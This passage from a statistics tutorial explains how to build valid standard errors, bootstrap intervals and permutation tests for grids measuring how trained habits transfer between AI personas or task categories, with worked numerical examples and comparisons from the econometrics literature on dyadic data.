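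Geometry is the weakest source on both scales, so that finding is less likely to depend on the choice of scale. The pairwise share in log-odds is probably mostly noise from the columns with scores near zero. The largest pairwise effect on that scale, from Puzzles to Graphs, comes from a score that rose from 1.2 to 2.6.

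## Which conclusions survive when the cells of a grid are not independent?

In the visual-puzzle grid from *Gym-V*, training on one category raised scores in the other categories by an average of 3.8 points. If the 30 off-diagonal cells were independent, that average would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 0.78 points, and a 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 5.4. But the cells are not independent. Cognition gained a lot from every source, for example, which raises five cells at once. A standard error that allows for this is about 1.90. With only six categories, the interval also extends about 2.6 standard errors either way, so it runs from −1.1 to 8.6. Because this interval includes zero, the evidence for positive transfer between puzzle categories in general is much weaker than the first interval suggests.

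Shared personas can make a result less certain, but they can also make a comparison more precise, because an effect present on both sides cancels out.

### Which cells vary together

The number of cells with each of the covariances given earlier determines how much dependence matters. For the Nerdy to Default cell in a grid of n personas, this table shows how many other off-diagonal cells there are of each kind.

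| Other cells | How many | With 15 personas | Covariance with Nerdy to Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same row: Nerdy to anyone else | n − 2 | 13 | Source variance |
| Same column: anyone else to Default | n − 2 | 13 | Recipient variance |
| Default's row or Nerdy's column, apart from the reversed pair | 2(n − 2) | 26 | Source–recipient covariance |
| Reversed pair: Default to Nerdy | 1 | 1 | Pairwise covariance + 2 × source–recipient covariance |
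| Cells with neither persona | (n − 2)(n − 3) | 156 | Zero |

This pattern doesn't depend on the details of the model. Marrs, Fosdick and McCormick (2017), in *Regression of exchangeable relational arrays*, assume only that the units are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their labels would not change the probability of the data. They prove that the cells of a single grid then have at most six distinct variances and covariances: the variance of a cell and the five values in the table. (The last is zero only by a further assumption, that cells with no persona in common are independent.)

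### The variance of the grid mean

Each source effect appears in n − 1 of the n(n − 1) cells, so it enters the grid mean with a weight of 1/n. Each recipient effect has the same weight. A persona therefore moves the mean by the sum of its two effects, divided by n. Each pairwise effect appears in only one cell and has a weight of 1/[n(n − 1)]. Adding up the variances gives:

variance of the mean = (source variance + recipient variance + 2 × source–recipient covariance) / n + (pairwise variance + pairwise covariance) / [n(n − 1)]

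Suppose a grid has 15 personas, a source variance of 0.4, a recipient variance of 0.1, a pairwise variance of 0.5 and no covariances. The variance of the mean is (0.4 + 0.1)/15 + 0.5/210 = 0.0357, so the standard error is 0.189. Treating the 210 cells as independent would instead give a variance of 1/210 and a standard error of 0.069. A 95% interval based on that smaller standard error would contain the true mean only about 53% of the time.

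The mean of 28 independent cells would have the same variance, 1/28 = 0.0357, so this grid of 210 cells gives about as much information about the mean as 28 independent cells would. Doubling the number of personas to 30 would raise the number of cells to 870, but the effective number only to 58.

A source–recipient covariance of 0.1, which here means a correlation of 0.5, would raise the standard error from 0.189 to 0.221, and a covariance of −0.1 would lower it to 0.150. The covariance from mutual transfer hardly matters here because the pairwise term is so small, but it isn't always safe to drop that term. *Network Data* (2019) warns that terms of this kind are negligible in large samples but may not be in small ones, and in the six-by-six textbook example the pairwise term makes up about a fifth of the variance of the mean.

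Treating the two directions of a pair as one cluster and all pairs as independent allows for mutual transfer but misses the source and recipient effects, which are nearly the whole problem. Graham (2019), in *Dyadic Regression*, simulated data on 200 units, which give 39,800 ordered pairs. Even with that many cells, 95% intervals of this type contained the true coefficient between 52% and 79% of the time, depending on the coefficient. Intervals that also allowed for shared units did so about 94% to 95% of the time.

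### Five common claims

The next table compares standard errors for the 15-persona example. The naive ones treat cells as independent, while the correct ones follow from the model and treat the personas as a sample from a wider population.

| Claim | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | Naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average transfer is above zero | 0.069 | 0.189 | Much too narrow |
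| Source A spreads more than source B | 0.304 | 0.277 | Slightly too wide |
| Transfer is stronger within a category (three categories of five) | 0.153 | 0.108 | Too wide |
| Transfer is stronger within a category (categories of ten and five) | 0.138 | 0.157 | Too narrow |

Two other claims, that sources differ at all and that A affects B more than B affects A, need a different treatment.

#### Average transfer is above zero

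Dependence between cells doesn't bias the estimated average in a complete grid, because every persona has equal weight in both roles. But the naive interval is too narrow, and increasingly so as the grid grows. In the example, the correct standard error is 2.7 times the naive one with 15 personas and 3.9 times with 30.

If strong sources were nearly always resistant recipients, to the same degree, however, each persona's two effects would cancel and the naive figure for the mean's precision would be about right. That pattern would be strange, but the covariance is worth estimating before assuming that the mean is less precise.

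#### Source A spreads more than source B

The way to compare two sources is to use only the columns they share. For a third persona k:

cell(A, k) − cell(B, k) = source(A) − source(B) + pairwise(A, k) − pairwise(B, k)

Subtracting one cell from the other cancels the recipient effect of k, because k is equally susceptible in both. Averaging these differences over the n − 2 shared columns estimates the gap between the two sources, with a variance of 2 × pairwise variance / (n − 2). Recipient effects don't fully cancel when whole-row averages are compared, because A's row includes B as a recipient and B's row includes A.

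Treating the two rows as unrelated samples makes the interval too wide, because the spread within each row includes differences between recipients. The interval is only slightly too wide in the example, where recipients vary very little, but much too wide in the puzzle grid. There, training on Graphs raised scores by an average of 3.7 points more than training on Geometry in the four categories that both could help. The standard error of that difference is 1.23 when calculated from the differences within each column, and 3.04 when the rows are treated as separate samples.

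Neither figure includes random variation between training runs. This variation shifts a whole row of the grid together, so it doesn't make the differences look more variable. If runs under the same persona have a variance of 0.10, the standard error in the 15-persona example should be 0.53 instead of 0.28.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose A and B in advance. Fifteen sources make 105 possible comparisons, and the gap between the highest and lowest rows will be large even if all the sources are equally strong. The comparison of Graphs with Geometry has this weakness too, because Geometry attracted attention for its low row.

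#### Sources differ at all

One-way analysis of variance, a standard test for whether sources differ, compares the spread between row averages with the spread within rows. Recipient effects add to the spread within rows but nearly cancel when row averages are compared, because the rows cover almost the same recipients. This dependence between cells therefore makes real differences between sources harder to detect.

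The puzzle grid is an extreme case. Its one-way test gives a ratio of 0.59 and a p-value of about 0.7, so the sources look no more different than chance would make them. Removing the column effects first, as a two-way analysis does, gives a ratio of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.04. The data are the same, but the second test no longer counts the gap between Cognition and Graphs as noise. (Mutual transfer disturbs the two-way test very little. One unlucky run on Geometry could still produce the result.)

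It is harder to establish how much sources differ than whether they differ. Fifteen personas provide only 14 independent pieces of information about the source variance, however many cells the grid has. If the estimate is 0.4 and the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 1.05. It is reasonable to conclude from a grid of this size that sources differ, but riskier to conclude that they matter four times as much as recipients.

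#### Transfer is stronger within a category

Suppose the 15 personas form three categories of five, such as villains, professionals and fantasy creatures. Each persona is then the source in the same proportion of within-category cells as between-category cells, and the same is true for recipients. Source and recipient effects therefore cancel exactly when the between-category average is subtracted from the within-category average, leaving only pairwise effects. The naive interval is too wide because it includes variance from the source and recipient effects, which can't affect this difference.

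The cancellation fails when categories differ in size. If there are ten villains and five professionals, villains make up most of the within-category average, so the comparison partly measures whether villains are strong sources or ready recipients. The naive interval becomes too narrow. The point estimate may also be biased, because if villains spread habits widely, within-category transfer will look high even without any special affinity between villains. Subtracting the source and recipient effects before comparing categories deals with both problems.

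The trade data in Hoff's paper show the same contrast between a property of a pair and a property of one member. For the distance between two countries, the standard error was 0.004 in a regression that treated all flows as independent and 0.005 in the social relations model. For the exporter's political openness, it rose from 0.004 to 0.016, and the apparent effect fell from about four standard errors to less than one. Similarly, the sample size for a claim that villains are stronger sources than professionals is 15 personas rather than 210 cells.

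#### A affects B more than B affects A

The raw difference between the two cells stands as a description of those two cells. It is poor evidence of a one-way link, because it has three ingredients:

cell(A, B) − cell(B, A) = [source(A) − source(B)] + [recipient(B) − recipient(A)] + [pairwise(A, B) − pairwise(B, A)]

In the example, this difference has a variance of 2.0 across pairs, half of which comes from source and recipient effects. Two personas can show a large difference simply because one is a strong source.

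A naive interval for the difference between a pair's two cells, based on the spread of the whole grid, is too wide when links tend to be mutual, since the two cells then rise and fall together, and too narrow when links tend to run one way. Even a corrected interval only describes how much such differences vary from pair to pair. The uncertainty in a particular difference depends on how accurately the researcher measured its two cells. With one run per persona, the researcher can't estimate that accuracy, but can check whether the difference is unusually large compared with those of other pairs. In the puzzle grid, the pairwise part of the gap between Logic and Cognition was 3.4 points, and it was larger for two of the other 14 pairs.

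### These personas or personas in general

A company that offers eight personalities may only want to know whether habits spread between those eight. The source and recipient effects are then fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from measurement. A conclusion that habits spread between personas in general also covers personas nobody has tested, so its uncertainty must also include the chance that the tested personas are unusual.

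Suppose that in the 15-persona example, 0.10 of the source variance is luck in training and 0.10 of the pairwise variance is noise in single cells. The average for these 15 personas then has a standard error of √(0.10/15 + 0.10/210), or 0.085, compared with 0.189 for personas in general. Without training luck, the first figure would fall to 0.022. Removing both training luck and cell noise would reduce the standard error for personas in general only to 0.169, because most of that uncertainty comes from having just 15 personas.

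So the naive standard error of 0.069 is wrong for both claims. For the claim about the tested personas, it is too small when runs vary a lot and too large when they don't.

The narrower claim also avoids having to define the wider population. In *Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering and Missing Data*, Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026) raise this problem for trade, where the distances between countries are fixed and it is unclear what a larger population of distances would represent. They prefer to draw conclusions conditional on the units observed. The case is less clear for personas, since a developer could write more of them, but those in a grid are rarely a random sample (a later section discusses this). When a paper doesn't explain well where its personas came from, the narrower claim seems better.

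### Standard errors that allow for shared personas

The standard errors so far rely on the social relations model. Economists and political scientists more often use dyadic cluster-robust standard errors, which Fafchamps and Gubert proposed in 2007. These allow any correlation between cells that share a persona, and assume only that cells with no persona in common are independent.

Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, worked out conditions under which the method is accurate in large samples. Let x(c) be the explanatory variables for cell c, and e(c) its residual, the gap between the actual score and the one the regression predicts. The estimated variance of the regression coefficients is:

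V = (X′X)⁻¹ × [Σ over c and d of shared(c, d) × e(c) × e(d) × x(c)x(d)′] × (X′X)⁻¹

X is the matrix of explanatory variables for all cells, and shared(c, d) is 1 if cells c and d have at least one persona in common and 0 otherwise. Every cell shares its personas with itself, so the sum includes the squared residuals. For the grid mean, the formula reduces to the sum of e(c) × e(d) over all c and d that share a persona, divided by [n(n − 1)]².

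Aronow and colleagues applied the method to a study of military disputes among 146 states. The study had found that shared membership of international organisations made disputes less likely, with a coefficient of −0.011. The standard error was 0.002 assuming independence, 0.005 allowing for repeated observations of the same pair, and 0.008 when also allowing for dependence between pairs that share a state. With the largest standard error, the coefficient was no longer statistically significant at conventional levels.

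#### Why the method struggles in small grids

The method replaces each unknown covariance with a product of two residuals. These residuals are systematically smaller than the true deviations because the fitted mean absorbs part of the persona effects. Residuals around a mean sum to zero, so the estimated variance would be exactly zero if the formula included every pair of cells. The formula avoids this by leaving out pairs with no persona in common, but its estimate still tends to be too small.

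In the 15-persona example, the estimated variance averages 0.0265, which is 26% below the true value of 0.0357. With 30 personas it would be 13% too low. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) derives the same rate for ordinary clusters that don't overlap. The relative bias is inversely proportional to the number of clusters, which in a persona grid equals the number of personas.

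In *Inference with Dyadic Data*, Tabord-Meehan (2015) simulated complete sets of pairs in which each unit had its own shock, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true coefficient.

| Units | Pairs | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 63.7% |
| 25 | 300 | 86.2% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92.1% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 93.6% |
| 250 | 31,125 | 94.3% |

Tabord-Meehan also proposed widening the intervals by using a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on how evenly the pairs are spread over units. This helps little when every pair is present, raising coverage with ten units only to 67.6%. Tabord-Meehan recommends having roughly 150 units, while Aronow and colleagues consider 50 to 100 enough. A grid of 15 personas has far fewer than either recommendation.

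The estimated variance can even be negative, which makes it impossible to calculate a standard error. This happens mostly in small samples.

#### Leaving out one persona at a time

The jackknife is a better choice for small grids. It removes one persona, along with its row and column, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this for every persona. The more the estimate moves, the larger the standard error. For the grid mean this has a simple formula. If t(i) is persona i's row average plus its column average, then:

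jackknife variance of the mean = (n − 1) / [n(n − 2)²] × Σ [t(i) − average of t]²

The jackknife estimate can't be negative, and it tends to be conservative. In the 15-persona example it averages 0.0385, about 8% too high. YoungStatS, a statistics website, gives a large-sample formula that divides the same sum of squares by n². With 15 personas, its variance is about a fifth smaller than the jackknife's, and the gap closes as n grows.

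For the average gain of 3.8 points in the puzzle grid, the methods give very different answers:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Cells treated as independent | 0.78 |
| Dyadic cluster-robust | 1.20 |
| Large-sample formula | 1.43 |
| Social relations model | 1.90 |
| Jackknife | 1.96 |

The social relations figure uses the variances estimated earlier, with a source–recipient covariance of 1.84 and a pairwise covariance of 0.55. Six categories are too few to estimate any of these numbers precisely, but their order matches the theory's prediction.

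Harrison and Jacho-Chávez (2026), in *Rate-Agnostic Wald Inference for Dyadic Regressions*, compared three of the methods in simulations of trade between 40 countries. Dyadic cluster-robust standard errors averaged between 81% and 87% of the true spread, while those that assumed independence averaged between 37% and 86%. Jackknife standard errors averaged between 109% and 139%, and were most accurate when about half of the possible trade flows were present. They also prove that a jackknife test does not reject a true hypothesis too often in large samples, even when some conditions for exact accuracy fail.

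Removing one persona at a time is less effective if several personas are similar, since the others can substitute for the missing one. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026) adapts this method, the jackknife, by removing each unit together with its neighbours. In a persona grid, that could mean removing all the villains at once.

#### Choosing a method

Marrs and colleagues propose a method that is more flexible than the social relations model but not fully flexible. They average the residual products of each kind, such as all those from the same row, and use the averages in place of the individual products. In their simulations with exchangeable units, the ordinary dyadic method typically had more than four times the bias of theirs. This gain is confined to regressions with explanatory variables. For the grid mean, the two methods are identical because the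 ordinary formula already gives every product the same weight.

For the mean of a grid with 10 to 30 personas, the best starting point is probably the formula based on the social relations model, with the jackknife as a check. Resampling whole personas is another option. If the formula and the jackknife differ a lot, one or two unusual personas may be responsible, and the individual jackknife estimates will show which. Dyadic cluster-robust standard errors are more useful for regressions on larger grids. Aronow and colleagues found that a random-effects model gave more precise estimates when its assumptions held, but that its standard errors could be far too small when a straight line was fitted to a slightly curved relationship.

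## Which bootstrap gives valid intervals?

The average of a transfer grid has standard-error formulas, but a researcher may also want an interval for the median cell, or for the share of persona pairs in which a habit appears in at least a tenth of answers. The bootstrap can give an interval for almost any statistic. The ordinary bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. Given 50 independent measurements, the researcher draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% serves as a 95% interval.

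Bootstrap samples have to vary the way new data would. Resampling single cells doesn't reproduce that variation, because a repeat of a persona study would use new personas, and each new persona changes a whole row and a whole column.

### Five ways to resample a grid

The table shows the approximate standard error each scheme gives for the grid mean, at three values of the source–recipient covariance. It uses the earlier example of 15 personas, with a source variance of 0.4, a recipient variance of 0.1 and a pairwise variance of 0.5. The last row adds the jackknife, which leaves out one persona at a time.

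| What the researcher resamples | Covariance −0.1 | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True standard error) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Single cells | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Rows only | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Columns only | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rows and columns separately | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Whole personas | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| (Jackknife) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Resampling cells fails badly because it breaks up the rows and columns, and most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sources and between recipients. Resampling rows keeps each source's scores together but uses the same recipients every time. The resulting interval is unsuitable for claims about personas in general, but it suits a company that will only deploy its own eight personas and wants to know how training under another persona would affect them.

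Resampling columns suits the comparison of two sources, A and B, chosen in advance. Subtracting B's score from A's in each shared column gives 13 differences in this example. Apart from the effects of randomness in training, these differences are an independent sample, so the ordinary bootstrap works on them.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies the fourth scheme, which draws rows and columns independently and fills the new grid with the cells where they cross. On a square grid, this treats Nerdy as a source and Nerdy as a recipient as unrelated, so the scheme can't capture the source–recipient covariance. In the table, its standard error moves slightly in the wrong direction as the covariance rises.

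The pigeonhole bootstrap is right for a rectangular grid, with one set of personas for training and a different set for testing. In a 15-by-15 grid of that kind with the same variances, it gives a standard error of about 0.193, against a true value of 0.189. *Inference for High-Dimensional Exchangeable Arrays* (Chiang, Kato and Sasaki, 2020) makes the same distinction. Data on books and readers are "separately exchangeable", because the books can be shuffled without shuffling the readers, while friendship data are "jointly exchangeable", because the same people label both the rows and the columns. A square persona grid is also jointly exchangeable, so the bootstrap has to draw each persona's row and column together.

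In some grids, a few personas are both sources and recipients, while the others are only one or the other. The natural compromise is to resample the shared personas jointly and the rest separately, but the theorems for the two pure cases don't cover this mixed case.

### The persona bootstrap, step by step

For a square grid of n personas:

1. Draw n personas at random with replacement.
2. Build a new n-by-n grid with the drawn personas, in the same order, as both its rows and its columns. Copy each score from the original cell for that source and that recipient.
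3. Leave blank every cell whose row and column hold the same persona, including cells between two copies of one persona.
4. Recalculate the statistic from the cells that remain.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the standard deviation and the middle 95% of the results.

Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove that joint resampling gives correct intervals in large samples for means, quantiles and many regression estimates. They assume that the units are exchangeable and that cells with no unit in common are independent. Their proof also requires an important condition, that the units have effects of their own.

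#### When the same persona is drawn twice

Step 3 deals with resampled cells that pair a persona with itself, a problem the ordinary bootstrap doesn't have. Suppose the draw from the three-persona toy grid is Nerdy, Nerdy, Default. Four of the six off-diagonal cells have scores (35 twice and 20 twice), but the other two stand for transfer from Nerdy to Nerdy. With 15 personas, an average of 14 of the 210 off-diagonal cells pair a persona with itself.

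Published methods differ in how they handle cells that pair two copies of the same item. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which resamples experimental conditions in neuroscience, leaves these cells out, and in its simulations this gave a good estimate of how much results vary with new conditions. Green and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Exchangeable Random Graphs*, work with networks of yes-or-no links and allow no link between copies, which amounts to a score of zero. A function documented on RDocumentation fills the cells with values drawn at random from the network, so that the density of links stays the same. A researcher with a persona grid might also be tempted to fill them from the recorded diagonal.

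| Cells for transfer from Nerdy to Nerdy | Average of the new grid |
|---|---|
| Left out | 27.5 |
| Set to zero | 18.3 |
| Filled at random from the grid | 25.0 (on average) |
| Filled with the diagonal score of 70 | 41.7 |

Filling the cells with diagonal values is the worst choice, because the diagonal measures learning instead of spread. Zeros make sense in a friendship network, where nobody can be their own friend, but they pull the average of a transfer grid towards zero. In the six-category puzzle grid, the bootstrap averages would centre on 3.1 points instead of 3.8. Davezies and colleagues' formula has the same effect, though they note that it becomes negligible as the number of units grows. Random filling avoids that bias but reduces the differences between personas. Leaving the cells out seems best for a transfer grid.

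It still underestimates the variance from source and recipient effects, because a persona drawn three times loses its cells with its own copies, so its influence on the average less than triples. In the 15-persona example with no covariance, this part of the variance is about a sixth too small. The part from pairwise effects is about 2.7 times too large, for a different reason, and the two errors nearly cancel. The close match in the first table therefore depends partly on the variances chosen.

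With very few personas, the first error dominates and the intervals are too narrow. Zu and Qin (2025) likewise warn in *Local bootstrap for network data* that resampling the members of a network directly often performs poorly in small and moderate samples. They instead draw each member with a set of neighbours and rebuild the links from connections between those sets.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) avoids copies by giving rows and columns random weights instead of drawing them. In a persona grid, each persona would get one random weight, and each cell's weight would be the product of its two personas' weights, so no persona drops out.

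The multiplier bootstrap leaves the grid unchanged. For each persona, the researcher adds the row average to the column average, subtracts twice the grid mean, and multiplies the result by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher then averages these products over personas. For a single grid mean, this only reproduces the large-sample formula that gave 1.43 for the puzzle grid, well below the jackknife's 1.96. The method is more useful for many averages at once, such as the grid means for 50 behaviours, because it can give intervals that hold simultaneously, as Chiang and colleagues prove.

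### Why the noise can count three times

The 2.7 comes from resampling both sources and recipients. Suppose personas don't differ as sources or recipients, so the cells are independent. Each cell's weight in a bootstrap sample is the product of its row's count and its column's count. Each count averages 1 and its square averages about 2, so the square of the product averages about 4. Subtracting the squared mean, 1, leaves a variance of about 3. In the ordinary bootstrap, each measurement has a single count with a variance of about 1, which is the right amount.

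Menzel (2016), in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, derives the same factor differently. Noise in single cells adds a little variation to the row averages, the column averages and the remainders. A bootstrap that draws row effects, column effects and remainders therefore includes the same noise three times.

With 15 personas, the factor is 2.7 and the standard error is about 65% too large. Overestimating it makes a researcher too cautious, which is safer than being overconfident but can hide real transfer.

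When personas do differ, the extra noise hardly matters. In the example, source and recipient effects add 0.0333 to the variance of the mean and pairwise effects add only 0.0024, so even tripling the pairwise part adds little to the total. A researcher can compare these two parts of the variance formula before trusting the bootstrap. If the source and recipient part isn't several times the pairwise part, the interval is probably too wide.

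When categories are equal in size, source and recipient effects cancel in the original grid if we compare transfer within categories to transfer between them. A bootstrap sample may contain eight members of one category and two of another, so the effects no longer cancel and the interval becomes even wider. A permutation test suits this comparison better.

### What the theorems rule out

It would be natural to look for a cleverer scheme that counts the noise once. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proves that none exists for the mean of a two-way table, as long as the random draws don't depend on the data. The unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean, for a table with m rows and n columns, is:

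(row mean square + column mean square − leftover mean square) / (m × n)

The variance estimate involves subtracting a mean square (a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom), so it is sometimes negative. McCullagh shows that any estimate built from squares and products of the scores must sometimes be negative if it is to converge on the right answer for every set of variances. But a bootstrap variance is the variance of a set of numbers, so it can never be negative.

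McCullagh's result does not rule out a bootstrap that adapts its resampling to the data. Menzel's bootstrap estimates the row effects, the column effects and the remainders. It then shrinks the drawn row and column effects to the extent that noise could have produced them, and multiplies each remainder by random numbers for its row and its column. One version converges to the correct distribution as the table grows, for any fixed set of variances. *Supplement to "Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions"* (Menzel, 2021) extends the method to data whose rows and columns are the same units.

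Menzel proves that no procedure, including this one, is uniformly consistent for the distribution of the mean under two-way clustering. A uniformly consistent procedure is one whose error is small beyond some sample size, whatever the true variances are. However large the table, some combination of small effects would give any procedure a large error. An interval can be valid in all cases only if it is deliberately too wide in some.

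The difficulty arises when cells are dependent but uncorrelated. Suppose half of all possible personas are villains and half are heroes, and a habit's score is +1 between two of the same type and −1 between opposites. Across the whole population, no persona is a better source or recipient than any other. But a grid with eight villains and seven heroes has a mean of −0.07, and one with twelve villains and three heroes has a mean of 0.31. Over many such grids, the mean can't fall much below zero, but its distribution has a long upper tail. Davezies and colleagues give the general form of this example and note that their bootstrap doesn't generally reproduce the mean's distribution in such cases.

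For most persona grids, having only 15 personas is a bigger concern than these theorems. The theorems matter when the estimated source and recipient variances are both close to zero, or when the pairwise effects fall into obvious families. A practical precaution is to bootstrap the ratio of the estimate's error to its standard error, recalculating both in every sample. If noise inflates both the error and the standard error, much of the inflation cancels. McCullagh finds that this ratio has the right distribution to a first approximation in two-way tables, and Menzel finds in a supplement that bootstrapping it restores lost power when the rows and columns have no effects. In a small square grid, though, the missing cells make each recalculated standard error unstable.

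### Intervals for the variances themselves

Measuring how much personas differ as sources or recipients requires intervals for variance components, for which the bootstrap has more serious problems. The source variance reflects how alike the scores in a row are. If a resample includes Default twice as a recipient, every row contains two copies of its Default score. The copies have identical noise, which makes the scores within a row look more alike and inflates the estimated source variance.

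For a rectangular grid with n rows and n columns, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives these average estimates:

bootstrap source variance = (1 − 1/n) × (source variance + pairwise variance / n)

bootstrap pairwise variance = (1 − 1/n)² × pairwise variance

The first formula also holds for recipients. With 15 personas on each side, the bootstrap estimates average 0.404 for a source variance of 0.40, 0.124 for a recipient variance of 0.10 and 0.436 for a pairwise variance of 0.50. If the recipient variance were zero, its bootstrap estimates would still average 0.031. Square grids have the same bias, and their missing cells make the correction harder to derive.

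Researchers in educational testing have studied this bias for tables of people by test items. In the mid-2000s, Tong and Brennan proposed general formulas to correct it. Brennan (2006) extended such corrections to any balanced random design, and added that the bootstrap has an advantage only for estimating the standard errors of the variances, not the variances themselves.

Li (2023) compared four methods in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* and found the bootstrap the most accurate across differently shaped data. But this accuracy depended on resampling differently for each variance: people for the variance between people, people and items for the variance between items, and items for the remainder. A square persona grid doesn't allow this because every persona is both a row and a column.

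Setting negative estimates to zero in every bootstrap sample makes many results pile up at zero, so the interval's lower end stays there whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Keeping the negative values avoids the pile-up but doesn't remove the bias from duplicates.

The calculation can fail in small grids because the social relations model needs at least four different personas. When a researcher draws six personas with replacement from the six-by-six textbook example, about 25% of the samples contain three or fewer different personas.

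#### Leaving out one persona at a time

The jackknife avoids duplicates. Removing a persona leaves a smaller but complete grid, and the usual formulas apply to it unchanged. For the textbook example, the results are:

| Persona left out | Source variance | Recipient variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | −0.16 |
| A | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| C | 1.42 | −0.25 |
| D | 2.43 | −0.10 |
| E | 0.65 | −0.05 |
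| F | 1.15 | −0.35 |

Removing D nearly doubles the source variance, and removing E halves it. The squared standard error is the sum of the squared distances of the six estimates from their average, multiplied by (n − 1)/n. This gives standard errors of 1.26 for the source variance and 0.46 for the recipient variance. The source standard error is almost as large as the estimate itself, so we can learn very little from six personas about how much sources differ in general.

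#### Exact formulas and simulation

Lashley (1995) observed that psychologists had been testing the parameters of the social relations model without anyone having established that the tests were valid. In 1996, Bond and Lashley published explicit standard errors for complete grids with one score per cell. If all the effects follow normal distributions, the standard error of the source variance comes mostly from one term:

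variance of the estimate ≈ 2 × (variance of the estimated source effects)² / (n − 1)

A second, much smaller term accounts for the uncertainty in the correction for pairwise effects. The two terms together give a standard error of 1.13 for the textbook example, fairly close to the jackknife's 1.26.

Adding and subtracting two standard errors would still give a poor interval, because variance estimates have a long upper tail. Under the same normality assumption, the sample variance of the six estimated source effects follows a scaled chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. If we treat the correction as known, the 95% interval for the source variance runs from 0.2 to 10.2.

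For the recipient variance, the same method gives an interval from 0 to 1.4. The estimate was negative, but the interval includes 1.31, the estimated source variance. The grid is therefore too small to show that recipients differ less than sources do, let alone that the personas are all equally susceptible.

The parametric bootstrap reaches similar answers by simulation. The researcher draws new source and recipient effects from normal distributions with the fitted variances and covariance, adds new pairwise effects, and refits the model to each simulated grid. This avoids the duplicates and gaps that come from drawing the same persona twice. Owen calls this kind of bootstrap more principled than the pigeonhole bootstrap, but warns that the models are hard to fit to severely unbalanced data. A complete persona grid doesn't have that problem.

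Simulation depends on the model being right. If the real personas form families, or if one is far outside the normal range, the simulated grids will be too regular. Researchers also can't simulate from a negative variance estimate, so they have to use zero instead. In that case, it is better to simulate under a range of recipient variances and keep every value that could plausibly have produced the observed estimate.

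Bayesian intervals come directly from the posterior distribution and account for uncertainty in all the variances at once. But the usual priors allow only positive variances, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that recipients differ. In a small grid, the upper end of the interval can also depend heavily on the prior.

For a complete grid, the chi-square interval is a sensible starting point, and the jackknife is a good check on it. If the jackknife standard error is much larger than the chi-square interval implies, a few unusual personas may be strongly influencing the estimate. Bayesian intervals are more useful when cells are missing.

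### Training runs and prompts inside personas

When each persona has several training runs, the better bootstrap for a claim about personas in general is to draw whole personas and keep all their runs. McCullagh tested six schemes for data with observations inside blocks and found that drawing personas and then drawing runs within each one gives too large a variance for the overall mean. The persona averages already differ partly because of luck in training, and resampling the runs adds that luck again.

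For a claim about only the tested personas, the researcher keeps every persona and resamples the runs within each. The resampling keeps each run's row of scores together because one trained model produced all of them. With R runs per persona, the resulting variance is (R − 1)/R times the correct value. With two runs per persona, it is half the correct value, so the researcher should double it.

Every persona answers the same prompts, so each bootstrap sample should use one draw of prompts for the whole grid. If a question about caves is drawn twice, it should count twice for every source and recipient. Drawing prompts separately for each cell would average out the reactions to particular prompts that make a fantasy persona look susceptible.

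Resampling personas and prompts together makes the triple counting worse. Each score's weight is then a product of three counts, and the variance from independent noise is about 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7 times too large. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports a simpler version of this problem, where a naive bootstrap over subjects and conditions counts some of the variance three times. It is usually safer to resample the prompts alone, with the personas fixed, and add the resulting variance to the variance from the persona bootstrap. The sum still counts some noise more than once, but the excess is much smaller.

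Repeated answers to one prompt don't need a bootstrap level of their own. Menzel's supplement shows that when every cell has the same number of independent observations, the researcher can average them first and treat the average as a single score.

### Which scheme for which question

| Question | Valid scheme | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How far do habits spread between personas in general? | Persona bootstrap without self-transfer cells, checked against the jackknife | Too wide if personas hardly differ as sources or recipients, and often too narrow with very few personas |
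| How far do they spread from one set of personas to a different set? | Pigeonhole bootstrap | Up to three times the true variance if neither set has effects of its own |
| How far would habits from new sources spread to these recipients? | Rows only | Doesn't cover other recipients |
| Does source A spread more than source B? | Columns only, using the differences between A and B | Leaves out luck in training, and A and B must be chosen in advance |
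| How far do habits spread between exactly these personas? | Training runs within each persona | Needs at least two runs per persona, and the variance needs multiplying by R/(R − 1) |
| Would other prompts give the same average? | Prompts only, with one draw for the whole grid | Covers only prompts like those tested |
| How much do personas differ as sources or recipients? | Chi-square interval or simulation from the fitted model, with the jackknife as a check | Long upper tail, and the first two assume normal effects |

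## Which permutation test answers which question?

A permutation test gives a p-value, whereas a bootstrap interval describes how far an estimate might move in new data. The researcher calculates a statistic from the grid, shuffles the grid many times in a way that would remove any effect of interest, and counts the shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original. If k of K random shuffles meet that condition, the p-value is (k + 1)/(K + 1). *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (Guo, Toulis and Wang, 2026) uses this form. The 1 is added because the observed arrangement is also a possible shuffle.

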